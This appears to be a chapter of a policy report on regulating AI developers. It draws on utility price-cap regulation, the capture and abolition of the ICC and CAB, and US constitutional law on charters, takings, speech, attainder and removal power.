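Under a price cap, the regulator sets a path for prices and lets the company keep whatever it earns within it. Britain applied this method to British Telecom in 1984. In a simple version:

next year's price = this year's price × (1 + inflation − *X*)

*X* is the rate at which the regulator expects the company to become more efficient. With inflation of 3 per cent and an *X* of 5 per cent, a price of $100 falls to $98. Regulators typically review the formula about every five years. Between reviews, a dollar saved on capital is worth as much to the company as a dollar saved on wages, so the Averch-Johnson effect largely disappears. It can return if the company expects the next review to base prices on its assets.

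A company has more reason to cut safety staff under a price cap, because it keeps the savings for longer. With five years between reviews instead of three, Alder would gain $500 million from the cut instead of $300 million. *X* would also be very difficult to set for AI, because the cost of a given ability can fall by more than half in a year. A cap that was too loose would give the developer enormous profits, while one that was too tight would force it to cut spending everywhere, including on safety.

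Evidence from electricity distribution suggests that explicit standards can protect service quality. Anna Ter-Martirosyan and John Kwoka studied 78 American distributors from 1993 to 1999 and found that customers of companies under price caps and similar schemes had longer power cuts, but that quality standards offset this effect. Such standards would be harder to apply to AI safety, which has no measure as simple as the length of a power cut.

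Performance-based rates raise or lower a company's earnings depending on how well it meets set targets. The rewards are usually small, often a few hundred thousand dollars or a few basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of return on equity, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Centering Electricity Affordability in the Utility Ratemaking Process*. Participants in the discussion that the paper summarises disagreed about whether such sums change what utilities do. If shareholders had supplied half of Alder's rate base, five basis points would be worth $10 million a year, a tenth of what Alder could save by cutting its safety staff.

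A larger reward could do harm if it depended on the wrong measure. PG&E's bonuses for reporting fewer leaks discouraged crews from finding them, and a reward for reporting fewer AI incidents would likewise discourage developers from finding incidents. A commission could instead hire outside testers and penalise the developer for any serious problems they found that it had not disclosed. The developer would then have a financial reason to look for those problems first.

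## The Interstate Commerce Commission and the Civil Aeronautics Board: capture and abolition

The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) regulated railways from 1887 and trucks from 1935, and the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) regulated airlines from 1938. For about forty years, the two federal agencies decided which companies could enter trucking and air travel, which routes each company served and what it charged. A state commission has a reason to keep other companies out of electricity delivery, which is close to a natural monopoly, but trucking and air travel can support many competitors. Both agencies became standard examples of regulatory capture, and Congress eventually abolished them.

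### Trucks under a railway commission

Congress created the ICC after the Supreme Court stopped the states from regulating interstate railway rates. Huntington (1952) recounts in *The Marasmus of the ICC* that the pressure for federal regulation came from farmers and merchants who had suffered from high and discriminatory charges. For its first thirty years the commission depended on their support, and the railways fought it. In 1920 Congress directed it to set rates that would earn the railways as a whole a fair return. Congress also let it set minimum rates, which protect carriers, rather than customers, by preventing undercutting.

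By the early 1930s trucks were taking freight from the railways. The ICC acknowledged in 1932 that hardly anyone wanted the commission to protect shippers from truckers' prices. "The demand has been chiefly from the railroads", it wrote, and the railways wanted minimum rates. The commission supported regulation anyway, and railway representatives helped to draft the legislation. Farm organisations, most industrial shippers and, at first, most truckers opposed the legislation.

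Under the Motor Carrier Act of 1935, truckers already in business could get certificates for their existing routes. A newcomer had to prove that "public convenience and necessity" required its service, and existing carriers could object. The ICC usually sided with the existing carriers if they could carry the goods themselves. Certificates also specified routes and types of cargo, so some trucks had to return empty. From 1948, carriers could set rates jointly without breaking antitrust law.

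The commission also favoured railways over truckers. From 1937 to 1940 it made truckers, but not railways, justify competitive price cuts, even after Congress gave both the same burden of proof in 1938.

The 1935 act exempted farm produce, which later made it possible to measure what regulation cost. The Agriculture Department found that trucking rates for dressed poultry fell by about a third after courts extended the exemption to it in the 1950s.

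### No new major airline in forty years

The airlines themselves wanted the CAB. They had lost money bidding against one another for mail contracts, and Congress feared that unrestrained competition would ruin a young industry the country might need in a war. The 1938 act gave the 16 existing major airlines permanent certificates and required the regulator to promote aviation.

The board never admitted another major airline. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications to enter scheduled domestic service and granted none. World Airways applied in 1967 to offer low-fare flights between New York and Los Angeles. The board waited more than six years, then dismissed the application because the evidence had become stale. It admitted some smaller regional airlines after the Second World War, but it subsidised them and mostly kept them off the main routes.

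The board controlled only flights between states, so airlines that stayed inside California or Texas could charge much less. Senate investigators compared fares on routes of similar length in the mid-1970s:

| Route | Miles | Under the CAB? | Approximate fare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles–San Francisco | 338 | No | $19 |
| Chicago–Minneapolis | 339 | Yes | $39 |
| Dallas–Houston | 239 | No | $14 on evenings and weekends, $23 at other times |
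| Las Vegas–Los Angeles | 236 | Yes | $29 |

The major airlines replied that California had good weather and unusually heavy traffic. Those conditions explained part of the gap in fares, but the California airlines also put more seats in each aircraft and filled more of them. Airlines under the CAB could not compete on price, so they competed by adding flights, and their aircraft flew about half empty. High fares therefore brought them only modest profits.

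### Huntington, Stigler and the revisionists

Huntington, a political scientist, explained the ICC's behaviour by its need for allies. An agency needs enough political support to protect its budget and powers. Once the commission had ended the worst railway abuses, farmers and shippers lost interest, so it turned to the railways, which defended it loyally. When President Truman proposed in 1950 to let the President choose the chairmen of several commissions, railway witnesses dominated the hearings on the ICC. The Senate rejected the ICC plan by 66 to 13 but let nearly identical plans for some other commissions take effect.

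Huntington thought this alliance was also ruining the commission, because the railways were declining and the alliance had alienated truckers, shipping lines and other government agencies. He wanted Congress to abolish the commission and replace it with three separate ones, for rail, road and water, inside the Commerce Department. A critic named Williams objected to the Commerce Department's role but, as Huntington pointed out in *The ICC Re-Examined*, did not defend the existence of the ICC "as such".

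In Huntington's account, the ICC began as the public's agency and drifted toward the industry it regulated. The economist George Stigler went further in 1971, arguing that industries normally obtain regulation for themselves from the start. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, quote his claim that regulation is "designed and operated primarily for [the industry's] benefit" and add that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his 1971 article.

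The theory rests on unequal stakes. Suppose a rule costs 50 million passengers $10 each a year and gives ten airlines $50 million each. No passenger will spend a day fighting over $10, but each airline will pay for lobbyists and campaign contributions. The industry gains no more than the public loses, but it is much better organised.

Stigler's theory fits the airline law of 1938 well. It also fits the trucking law of 1935, if the railways were the industry that obtained the regulation, but it fits the ICC's origins in 1887 badly. ProMarket's fifty-year reappraisal puts overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article.

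In *A Revisionist History of Regulatory Capture*, the historian William Novak (2014) questions the story behind both theories. He observes that the idea of capture has dominated debate about economic regulation for more than two generations. Special interests had corrupted American legislatures long before federal commissions existed, and reformers created commissions partly to escape that corruption. On this view, abolishing an agency may simply return its decisions to a legislature that the same companies can influence.

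### Telling capture from honest error

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, criticise scholars for often treating a plausible story as proof of capture. Such scholars often cite an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the ICC's repeal. Olney expected that an older commission would take "the business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss respond that one interested lawyer's prediction is not evidence of what the commission did. They also warn against inferring capture from a rule's survival, since rules may last because the public likes them or because American laws are hard to change.

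Their own definition, quoted in a review by Wallach, is much stricter. Regulation counts as captured only if it repeatedly moves away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". An investigator therefore has to establish what rule would have served the public interest, show that the agency departed from it, and trace the departure to something the industry did.

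If a regulator's mistakes are honest, some of them should hurt the industry, and officials should correct them when better evidence appears. Mistakes that always favour established companies and survive contrary evidence point to capture, especially if there are records of those companies asking for them. But even a consistent bias can be innocent. The political scientist Nolan McCarty argues that regulators of a very complex industry may favour it simply because they depend on it for information. An AI regulator would depend on AI developers in this way from the start.

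By these tests, the case against the ICC is strong. Railway representatives helped write the trucking law, the commission knew that shippers had not asked for it, and it kept its unequal burden of proof after Congress had changed the law. The CAB is harder to judge. Its refusals protected the airlines, but Congress had told it to promote them, and many officials believed that competition would bankrupt them. In 1975 a report by the board's own staff recommended ending the protection, which a fully captured agency would probably not have produced.

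Proof of capture still does not settle what to do about it. Moss and Carpenter, in *Conclusion*, the last chapter of the same book, call capture weak if the regulation remains worth having and strong if the public would be better off without it. If a rule has benefits *B* and costs *K*, and capture destroys value *C*, the rule is worth keeping as long as:

*B − K − C > 0*

A rule with benefits of $10 billion and costs of $6 billion still leaves the public $1 billion better off if it loses $3 billion to capture. If it loses $5 billion, the public is $1 billion worse off, and Congress should repair or repeal the rule. Moss and Carpenter suspect that such strong capture is rare. Airline fare and entry controls were probably an example by the 1970s, because competition could already do most of what the board was supposed to do, so the controls had little benefit. Safety rules for AI could have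 very large benefits, since they might prevent a catastrophe, so even considerable capture might be a reason to reform them rather than abolish them.

### How Congress closed both agencies

Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings on the CAB in early 1975. Stephen Breyer, a law professor who later joined the Supreme Court, organised the hearings, which publicised the California and Texas fares when voters were angry about inflation. Ralph Nader and President Ford both supported reform. Most airlines and their unions opposed it, though United, the largest airline, eventually supported it.

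In 1977 President Carter chose the economist Alfred Kahn to chair the CAB. Kahn at first suggested swapping places with whoever was to head the Federal Communications Commission, who "can't possibly know less than I about the airline industry", according to *After Airline Deregulation and Alfred E. Kahn*. He let airlines offer deep discounts and start new routes. Traffic and profits rose, which made the industry's warnings of ruin less convincing. The Airline Deregulation Act of October 1978 phased out the board's control of routes and fares and scheduled the board to close on 1 January 1985.

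Carter's appointees to the ICC likewise began admitting more truckers before Congress acted. Two 1980 laws then made it much easier to enter trucking and let railways set most of their own rates. Congress abolished the commission at the end of 1995 and gave its remaining duties to a smaller board.

An industry that controls its regulator should be able to prevent deregulation. The airlines and truckers failed to do so partly because the laws used vague terms such as "public convenience and necessity", which new commissioners could reinterpret to reduce the value of protection before Congress voted. The airlines also had less to defend, because they had spent much of the gain from high fares on half-empty flights. That does not explain trucking, where the gains were still large. Sam Peltzman, who had extended Stigler's theory, acknowledged in 1989 that trucking fit the theory poorly.

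Presidential appointments were decisive in both cases. The railways had been right, given their interests, to oppose presidential control of the ICC in 1950. Political control can be abused, but here it let reformers into agencies that had grown too close to the companies they regulated. An AI commission completely insulated from elected officials might be harder to free from industry capture.

### Prices, wages and lost service

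Average airfares, adjusted for inflation, fell considerably. They had already been falling before 1978 as aircraft improved, so economists compare them with the fares the old rules would have produced. Kahn put the reduction at 10 to 18 per cent by 1990, and Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston estimated 22 per cent for 1993. Rates for full truckloads, adjusted for inflation, fell by about 25 per cent between 1977 and 1982.

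A trucking certificate that had sold for several hundred thousand dollars in the mid-1970s was worth very little by 1982, because it no longer gave its holder much protection from competition. The share prices of general freight carriers also fell as reform approached. The economist Nancy Rose found that union drivers' wage premium over non-union drivers fell from about 50 per cent before the reforms to less than 30 per cent afterwards. She estimated that union members had received roughly two-thirds of the industry's gains from regulation. Capture can therefore benefit a regulated company's employees as well as its owners, which is one reason such rules have broad political support.

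Many new airlines opened after 1978, but most failed or merged. By the mid-2010s four airlines carried about 80 per cent of domestic passengers. Fares were often higher at airports dominated by one airline. Some small towns lost their jet service or all their flights, and the federal government still subsidises flights to others. An essay in The American Prospect (1992) concluded that the deregulators had been right about only one thing, that airline managers knew better than officials what customers wanted. Reformers had assumed that airlines did not need to be big to be efficient.

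Borenstein and Rose (2014), in *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?*, acknowledge the market power of dominant airlines and the industry's unstable profits, but find little reason to question deregulation. That seems right, although some of the industry's concentration came from mergers that antitrust officials could have blocked.

### Safety in a separate agency

Congress could close the CAB without closing the office that inspected aircraft. The board controlled fares and, until 1958, also wrote airline safety rules. Congress then gave that job to what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In 1967 it transferred the board's accident investigations to another body and moved railway and truck safety out of the ICC. The railways had opposed a similar transfer when a commission on government organisation proposed it in 1949.

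After the 1978 act, a new airline no longer had to prove that the public needed it, but it still had to satisfy the FAA that it could fly safely. Dozens did so, which is good evidence that strict safety licensing can coexist with open entry.

Kahn reported that accident rates from 1979 to 1990 were 20 to 45 per cent lower than before deregulation, depending on the measure. Aircraft and air traffic control were improving anyway, so the lower rates show only that competition did not stop the improvement, not that it made flying safer. Arnold Barnett and Mary Higgins found in 1989 that airlines founded after deregulation had a worse safety record than established ones, though the comparison is uncertain because there were so few crashes.

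Rose's work on airline finances suggests why competition might still be dangerous. She studied 35 large airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that lower profits tended to go with more accidents, especially among the smaller ones. A company short of money can cut maintenance or training long before anyone notices. But protecting every airline's profits would be an expensive remedy, because airlines need not spend the money on safety. Before 1978 they spent much of it on extra flights.

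A separate safety agency can also be captured. The FAA long had a legal duty to promote aviation as well as regulate it. In February 1996, some of its staff recommended that ValuJet, a fast-growing low-cost airline, be recertified, but the airline was still flying in May, when one of its planes crashed and killed 110 people. Congress removed most of the promotional duty that year. The FAA later let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

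Separating safety testing from economic regulation would still be valuable for AI. The Authority in Jayapal's framework would both charter smaller companies and run the safety tests. If it began to protect established developers, Congress could not abolish it without also losing the testers. A safety agency with no power over prices or the number of competitors would have less to offer an established developer. It should judge new models only on safety, not on market need, and apply the same tests to companies already in business. The 1935 trucking law, by contrast, gave existing carriers their certificates on much easier terms than newcomers received.

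Rose's findings also suggest that the agency should watch developers' finances. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a railway-style crash could let dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. A developer running out of money might cut its testing or security well before a rival buys it. Like a good airline inspector, the agency could examine that developer more often without trying to keep it profitable.

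## Constitutional limits on imposing a charter or utility rules on existing AI companies

The trucking and airline laws of the 1930s gave existing companies their certificates on easy terms, so those companies had little reason to sue. Jayapal's framework could force Google to give up either AI or its data centres, and require OpenAI to win a vote in Congress to stay in business. Both companies would almost certainly challenge it in court.

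Incorporation in Delaware would give existing AI companies little protection against a federal charter requirement or federal utility rules. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the Supreme Court treated a corporate charter as a contract that a state may not impair, but it relied on the Contract Clause, which binds only the states, not Congress. In 1904, the Northern Securities Company argued that New Jersey had authorised it to hold the shares of competing railways, but the Court held that no state could license a company to break federal law.

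### The power to require a charter

The Constitution does not mention corporations, and Maryland relied on that omission when it taxed the Second Bank's Baltimore branch. Chief Justice John Marshall, writing for a unanimous Court in *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), answered that Congress may use any appropriate means to exercise the powers it does have, including creating a corporation. The bank was such a means because it helped the government collect taxes, borrow and pay its armies. Congress could therefore create a new AI company, as it created Comsat. But the Second Bank's investors had invested voluntarily, so *McCulloch* does not settle whether Congress can impose a charter on an existing company.

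Congress's power to impose a charter or utility rules on existing AI companies would have to come from the commerce clause, which lets it regulate trade among the states. The Supreme Court ruled in 1895 that sugar refining was not commerce, so lawmakers in the 1900s doubted that the clause covered manufacturing. The Court abandoned that distinction beginning in 1937. A developer that sells a chatbot in fifty states is plainly in interstate commerce. Even a developer that only uses its model in-house buys chips across state lines. And in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Court let Congress ban home-grown marijuana because home growing as a whole affects the national market. Five justices concluded in 2012 that the clause did not let Congress require uninsured people to buy health insurance, but a charter rule would apply only to companies that had chosen to enter the business.

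The closest precedent is a 1935 law on electricity and gas holding companies. It barred them from interstate commerce until they registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and later made many of them sell scattered utilities or dissolve. The Supreme Court upheld the registration rule in 1938 and the forced sales in *North American Co. v. SEC* (1946). North American had to comply even though it held a New Jersey charter.

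A bill that turned Delaware corporations into federal ones would be more open to constitutional challenge. In *Hopkins Federal Savings v. Cleary* (1935), the Court refused to let state-chartered savings associations convert to federal charters without their state's consent. The decision predates the broad reading of the commerce clause, so its weight today is uncertain. Jayapal's framework, which would leave state charters in place, seems to avoid the problem. To defend a tax on unchartered developers, Congress could rely on *Veazie Bank v. Fenno* (1869), which upheld a similar tax on state banknotes.

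### Utility status and the right to a fair return

A developer could not defeat utility regulation by arguing that AI is not a utility. The owners of Chicago's grain elevators made a similar argument against a state limit on storage charges in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877). The Supreme Court upheld the limit because grain from several western states had to pass through a few elevators, which made the business "affected with a public interest". For the next half-century, judges decided which businesses belonged in that category. In 1932 the Court ruled that the ice business did not, and struck down an Oklahoma law that required new ice companies to prove the public needed them.

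*Nebbia v. New York* (1934) largely ended this sorting. Leo Nebbia, a Rochester grocer, had sold two quarts of milk and a loaf of bread for 18 cents, the legal minimum for the milk alone. The Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four and held that price control was not limited to a fixed class of businesses. A rule only had to be a reasonable means to a proper end. The Court took the same approach to federal coal prices in 1940. Congress would therefore not have to prove that frontier models are a natural monopoly. It could probably rely on evidence that many businesses depend on a few suppliers.

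A regulator that sets prices must leave the company a fair return. *Smyth v. Ames* (1898) based that return on the "fair value" of the company's property, which commissions had to judge partly from the company's earnings and the market price of its shares. This was circular, because earnings and share prices depend on the prices the commission allows. In *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas* (1944), the Court stopped prescribing a method and instead judged rates by their result. It said the return should match what investors could earn on other businesses of similar risk, and should let the company keep its credit and raise capital.

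This test gives regulators wide discretion. In *Duquesne Light v. Barasch* (1989), Pennsylvania had barred a utility from charging customers for its $35 million share of nuclear plants that were prudently planned but later cancelled. The Court found no violation because the company's overall return was still adequate. In *Verizon v. FCC* (2002), the Court let regulators price access to telephone networks at what the most efficient network would now cost, even though the companies had spent more on their existing networks.

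Suppose a developer spent $10 billion to train a model and a rival could match it a year later for $3 billion. A commission using the *Verizon* method could base prices on the $3 billion. The developer would have a claim only if the total result left it unable to attract investors, who demand high returns from a business this risky. Its claim would be stronger if the commission kept changing methods. In *Duquesne*, the Supreme Court warned that a regulator could not make investors bear the cost of bad investments and then deny them the gains from good ones. A commission that disallowed the cost of failed training runs while capping the profits from successful ones would come close to doing that.

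### Forced sales, inspectors and access to models

The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property. If a rule only reduces the property's value, courts usually apply the test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), in which the city had refused to let a railway build a tower over Grand Central Terminal. Under this test, they weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing and the character of the government's action.

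Forced divestiture would probably survive a takings challenge. The owner keeps the proceeds of the sale, and the Supreme Court rejected a takings claim on similar facts in *North American*. A company that had to sell a $100 billion cloud business quickly for $70 billion would lose 30 per cent. In 1915, the Court allowed a loss of more than 90 per cent when Los Angeles closed a brickyard and the land fell in value from $800,000 to $60,000. Developers would also struggle to say that regulation surprised them, since Altman suggested to a Senate committee in May 2023 that powerful models be licensed.

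On-site inspections raise a different issue because inspectors physically enter the property. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held, without applying a balancing test, that California had taken farms' property by letting union organisers onto their land for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. But the opinion excepted access that the government requires in return for a licence, if it relates to the licensed activity, and gave safety inspections as an example. Inspections by AI examiners fit that exception well, but they would also need to satisfy the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches. In 2015 the Court counted only four industries, including mining and gun dealing, in which it had allowed routine inspection without a warrant. An AI statute should therefore let a company take its objections to a neutral official before an ordinary search.

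Testing a model in a government facility would mean handing over its weights, which are among the developer's most valuable secrets. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) established that trade secrets are property, but a pesticide maker had no takings claim over data it submitted to register its product if it knew the government might disclose them. It did have a claim if the law had promised secrecy. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government argued that it could likewise require farmers to hand over some of their raisins as a condition of selling the rest. The Court disagreed, noting that raisins are not dangerous pesticides. A developer would rely on *Horne*, and the government would respond that the model is dangerous, as pesticides are. That response would be stronger for a model that could help someone make a weapon than for one that transcribes meetings.

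In a first AI case on trade secrets, Elon Musk's xAI is suing to block a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. According to Lawfare, xAI argued that forced disclosure takes its secrets without compensation. A federal judge denied a preliminary injunction in March 2026. The judge accepted that details of datasets could "hypothetically" be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too abstract, according to the opinion as quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). A developer that identified a particular secret and showed how the law would expose it might do better.

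A shutdown order that destroys a model's entire commercial value does not automatically entitle the owner to compensation. Kansas made a brewery nearly worthless when it banned alcohol, and the Supreme Court required no compensation in *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887). The company would still be entitled to a hearing. In an emergency, the government can hold the hearing afterwards, as the Court allowed in 1908 when Chicago wanted to destroy a company's poultry as rotten.

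A developer's right to a hearing depends on what the law entitles it to. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) advises legislators to define exactly what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A developer with a ten-year charter would presumably have a property right in it for that term, so revoking it early would require notice and a hearing. Once the term ended, the developer might have no such right unless the statute gave it a reasonable claim to renewal.

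### Is a model speech?

Developers would probably rely most heavily on the First Amendment. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, bases the argument on Americans' right to receive ideas whatever their source and publishers' right to editorial control. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Texas and Florida laws on social media, the Supreme Court found that a platform expresses itself when it decides which posts to show. Barthold extends this reasoning to a developer's choice of training data, alignment goals and guardrails. By September 2026 Barthold was working for NetChoice, the trade group that brought the case.

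The extension is plausible for some choices and weak for others. A developer that writes instructions on how its model should discuss abortion is making something like an editorial decision, but it makes no such decision about an answer it never anticipated. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised this difficulty in a separate opinion in *Moody*, asking whether a platform still expresses itself if it leaves the judgement to an AI tool.

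Older cases on software draw a similar line. In the 1990s a graduate student, Daniel Bernstein, challenged a rule that required him to get an export licence to publish his encryption program. An appeals panel agreed in 1999 that programmers use source code to communicate with each other, but the dispute ended without a final ruling. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another court upheld an order against posting code that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the code did. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights, which are trillions of numbers that only a machine can use. They acknowledge a difficulty with this view, which is that a language model's function is to produce language.

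Trial courts have started to address whether chatbot output is protected speech. A mother sued Character.AI after her teenage son, who had been using its chatbot, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to dismiss the case. *Is AI Chatbot Output Protected Speech Under the First Amendment?* quotes the judge as "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", but the judge did let the company assert its users' right to receive speech. The case then settled, and Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* reported in July 2026 that courts had still given no definitive guidance.

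Other recent rulings have mostly gone against the companies, but at early stages. Google must defend a defamation suit over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). OpenAI has raised a First Amendment defense against a widow who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband, and Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes her reply. In a social media case, a judge in San Jose read *Moody* as protecting a platform's decisions to block speech but not its decisions to recommend it. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticizes that distinction. If the distinction survives, an AI model's refusals might get more protection than its answers.

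Even if AI output counts as speech, that would not exempt a developer from regulation. Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability*, accepts that much AI output is speech but thinks the outcome depends on a rule's purpose and its effect on expression. Defamation, for example, has no constitutional protection, whether a person or an AI produces it. At a Capitol Hill panel recorded by NetCaucus (2026), the privacy lawyer Megan Iorio likewise said that some of a developer's decisions are expressive and that there is "no extreme answer".

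### Approval before release

Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that stop speech before anyone hears it. Since *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the government has almost never been able to forbid a publication in advance. Mark and Scher think that classifying AI research as secret would be a prior restraint, lawful only to prevent a direct, immediate and irreparable danger. They expect courts to be more lenient towards government approval of models, treating it as an administrative licence.

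A law that requires a licence for speech must include procedural safeguards. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) struck down a film censorship law because the censor could delay a film indefinitely. The Court required a quick decision within a fixed time, with the burden on the censor to go to court and prove its case. For permits unrelated to content, later decisions relaxed the requirement that the government go to court and prove its case. An AI law would be much safer from legal challenge with a firm deadline and narrow grounds for refusal. OpenAI's proposal would let a developer go ahead if the evaluator is late, a rule more likely to satisfy a court than to protect the public. Congress could instead let the agency extend the deadline only if it persuaded a court that a specific danger remained.

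The grounds for refusal matter even more than the timing. If a rule barred models that give a novice a working method for making a pathogen, a court would probably treat it as a rule about a dangerous function, like the DVD code, and ask whether it goes further than a substantial public interest requires. The court would apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, to a rule barring models whose answers on immigration are unbalanced. In *TikTok v. Garland* (January 2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that would shut TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it, because Congress was mainly worried about foreign access to users' data, not about what people posted.

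A law with a good purpose can still be unconstitutional if it defines what it bans too broadly. In July 2026 xAI sued to block Minnesota's ban on tools that undress people in photographs. In an article included in Masnick and Gellis's *strict scrutiny*, Masnick condemns such tools but calls the law hopelessly overbroad. Jayapal's ban on any model that could facilitate crime has the same weakness.

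Disclosure rules face a separate First Amendment test because they compel companies to speak. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that the judge in xAI's challenge to California's training-data law could choose among three standards: a lenient one for factual, uncontroversial statements about a product, a middle one that asks whether the law demands more than it needs to, and strict scrutiny, the harshest. The judge chose the middle standard and warned that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning later. The case is now on appeal, and the Knight Institute's brief in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports greater transparency.

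Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgements. Jayapal's quarterly certifications would be easier to defend if an executive had to certify that the company ran a named test on a given date, rather than that the model is safe. Confidential reports to an examiner should also be easier to defend than public ones.

### A vote on each company

The Constitution bans bills of attainder, laws that single out someone for punishment without a trial. In 1946 the Supreme Court struck down a law that cut off the salaries of three named federal employees whom a congressman had accused of subversion. But a law may name one person if it has a genuine purpose other than punishment, as the Court held in 1977 when it upheld a law that put President Nixon's papers in federal custody.

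The Supreme Court has not decided whether the Constitution's ban on bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a particular person or group without a trial, protects companies, but lower courts have applied it to them. After a leak closed one of Consolidated Edison's nuclear reactors in 2000, New York barred the company from charging customers for the costs of the outage. A federal appeals court struck down the law in 2002 because it punished the company. The TikTok law also named its target, but an appeals court upheld it in December 2024 because requiring TikTok's owner to sell it served national security and resembled ordinary limits on what business a company may enter.

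An act granting a developer a charter would punish nobody, but an act cancelling one after speeches about the developer's executives lying might count as punishment and so be a bill of attainder. Jayapal's framework creates a harder case, because a charter would lapse if Congress did nothing. The developer would have no new law to challenge as an attainder, and courts rarely examine why a bill failed. It could challenge the original charter requirement for giving Congress unlimited discretion, but that claim would be novel. Congress also could not leave the decision to one chamber or a committee, because *INS v. Chadha* (1983) requires a vote of both chambers and presentation to the President. Letting an agency decide under published standards, as the framework already does for smaller companies, would avoid most of these problems.

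Congress would have to give that agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Court has accepted very loose ones, including the "public interest" for broadcasting licences, and in 2025 it rejected a challenge to the FCC's telephone subsidy fund. The closest case is *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947), which let a federal board seize savings associations under a statute with hardly any standards. The Court reasoned that banking supervisors had long experience to guide them, unlike officials creating new crimes in "uncharted fields". AI supervisors have no such experience, so Congress should list the dangers to test for and the grounds for refusal.

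An agency could not create the charter system on its own under an older statute. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied to power station emissions in 2022, Congress must clearly authorise agency decisions of great economic importance. Mark and Scher expect these administrative limits, along with slow rulemaking, to obstruct model approvals more than the First Amendment. The certified nonprofits in Jayapal's plan could run tests, but a public official should make the final decision.

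### When a chartered company becomes part of the government

In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court held that a corporation is part of the government for First Amendment purposes if the government created it by special law, for governmental objectives, and keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors. Amtrak had refused to let an artist display an advertisement attacking the Coors brewing family on a billboard in New York's Pennsylvania Station. The Court held that the First Amendment bound Amtrak even though its statute stated that it was not a government agency.

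Comsat would fail the last part of that test because the president appointed only three of its fifteen directors. A Delaware developer that had to add three outside directors to a board of nine would fail both the first and last parts. Lower courts have even treated Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as private during their long conservatorship, because the government's control is supposedly temporary. By contrast, a national AI company with a board majority appointed by the president could not refuse a customer because of the customer's political views, and a court might have to decide whether its chatbot's refusals were censorship.

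Requiring a few board seats should be fairly safe constitutionally, because shareholders would keep their shares and most of their votes. Congress already requires listed companies to have independent audit committees.

### Who can dismiss the regulator

*Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) let Congress bar the President from dismissing members of bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) unless he showed a serious fault. The Supreme Court overruled that case by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, because her service did not fit his priorities. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, who must therefore be able to dismiss anyone who uses it. An agency uses executive power whenever it enforces a law against private parties, whether by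 making rules, deciding cases or suing.

Jayapal's proposed Authority would do the same, so the President could almost certainly dismiss its members at will. On the same day, the Court voted five to four to protect the governors of the Federal Reserve from at-will dismissal. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the majority relied on the First and Second Banks of the United States, whose directors had a say in monetary policy without answering to the President. It suggests that courts may now look for similar founding-era examples before protecting other officials, and there are none for an AI regulator.

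*Slaughter* left Congress room to create independent bodies that have no executive power, and noted that Congress has also chartered the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University. An institute that only tested models and published the results might therefore keep its independence, while an official whom the president could remove decided how to respond. The public-interest director on a developer's board probably exercises no executive power either, though giving the director a statutory right to block releases would weaken that argument.

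The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists procedural options, such as requiring a quorum or a supermajority. If three of an agency's five members belonged to the President's party, a four-vote requirement would mean that at least one member of the other party had to agree. But the President could dismiss the dissenters, so the rule would work only if their seats had to go to the other party and the Senate insisted on independent replacements. Empty seats could also stop the agency from acting, as happened at the Tennessee Valley Authority.

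### Legal risk by provision

These ratings assume that Congress passes a new statute and that it applies to companies already in business.

| Provision | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Charter requirement | Low if an agency applies published standards; medium if Congress votes on each company | The commerce power covers it, but a hostile vote on one company could be a bill of attainder |
| Price control | Low | Any industry can qualify after *Nebbia*; a developer would have to show that its total return was inadequate |
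| Pre-release approval | Medium for dangerous capabilities; very high for opinions | It may be a prior restraint, so it needs a deadline, narrow grounds and quick access to a court |
| Board seats | Low for a minority; medium for a presidential majority | Congress already regulates boards; a majority could help make a company created by special law part of the government |
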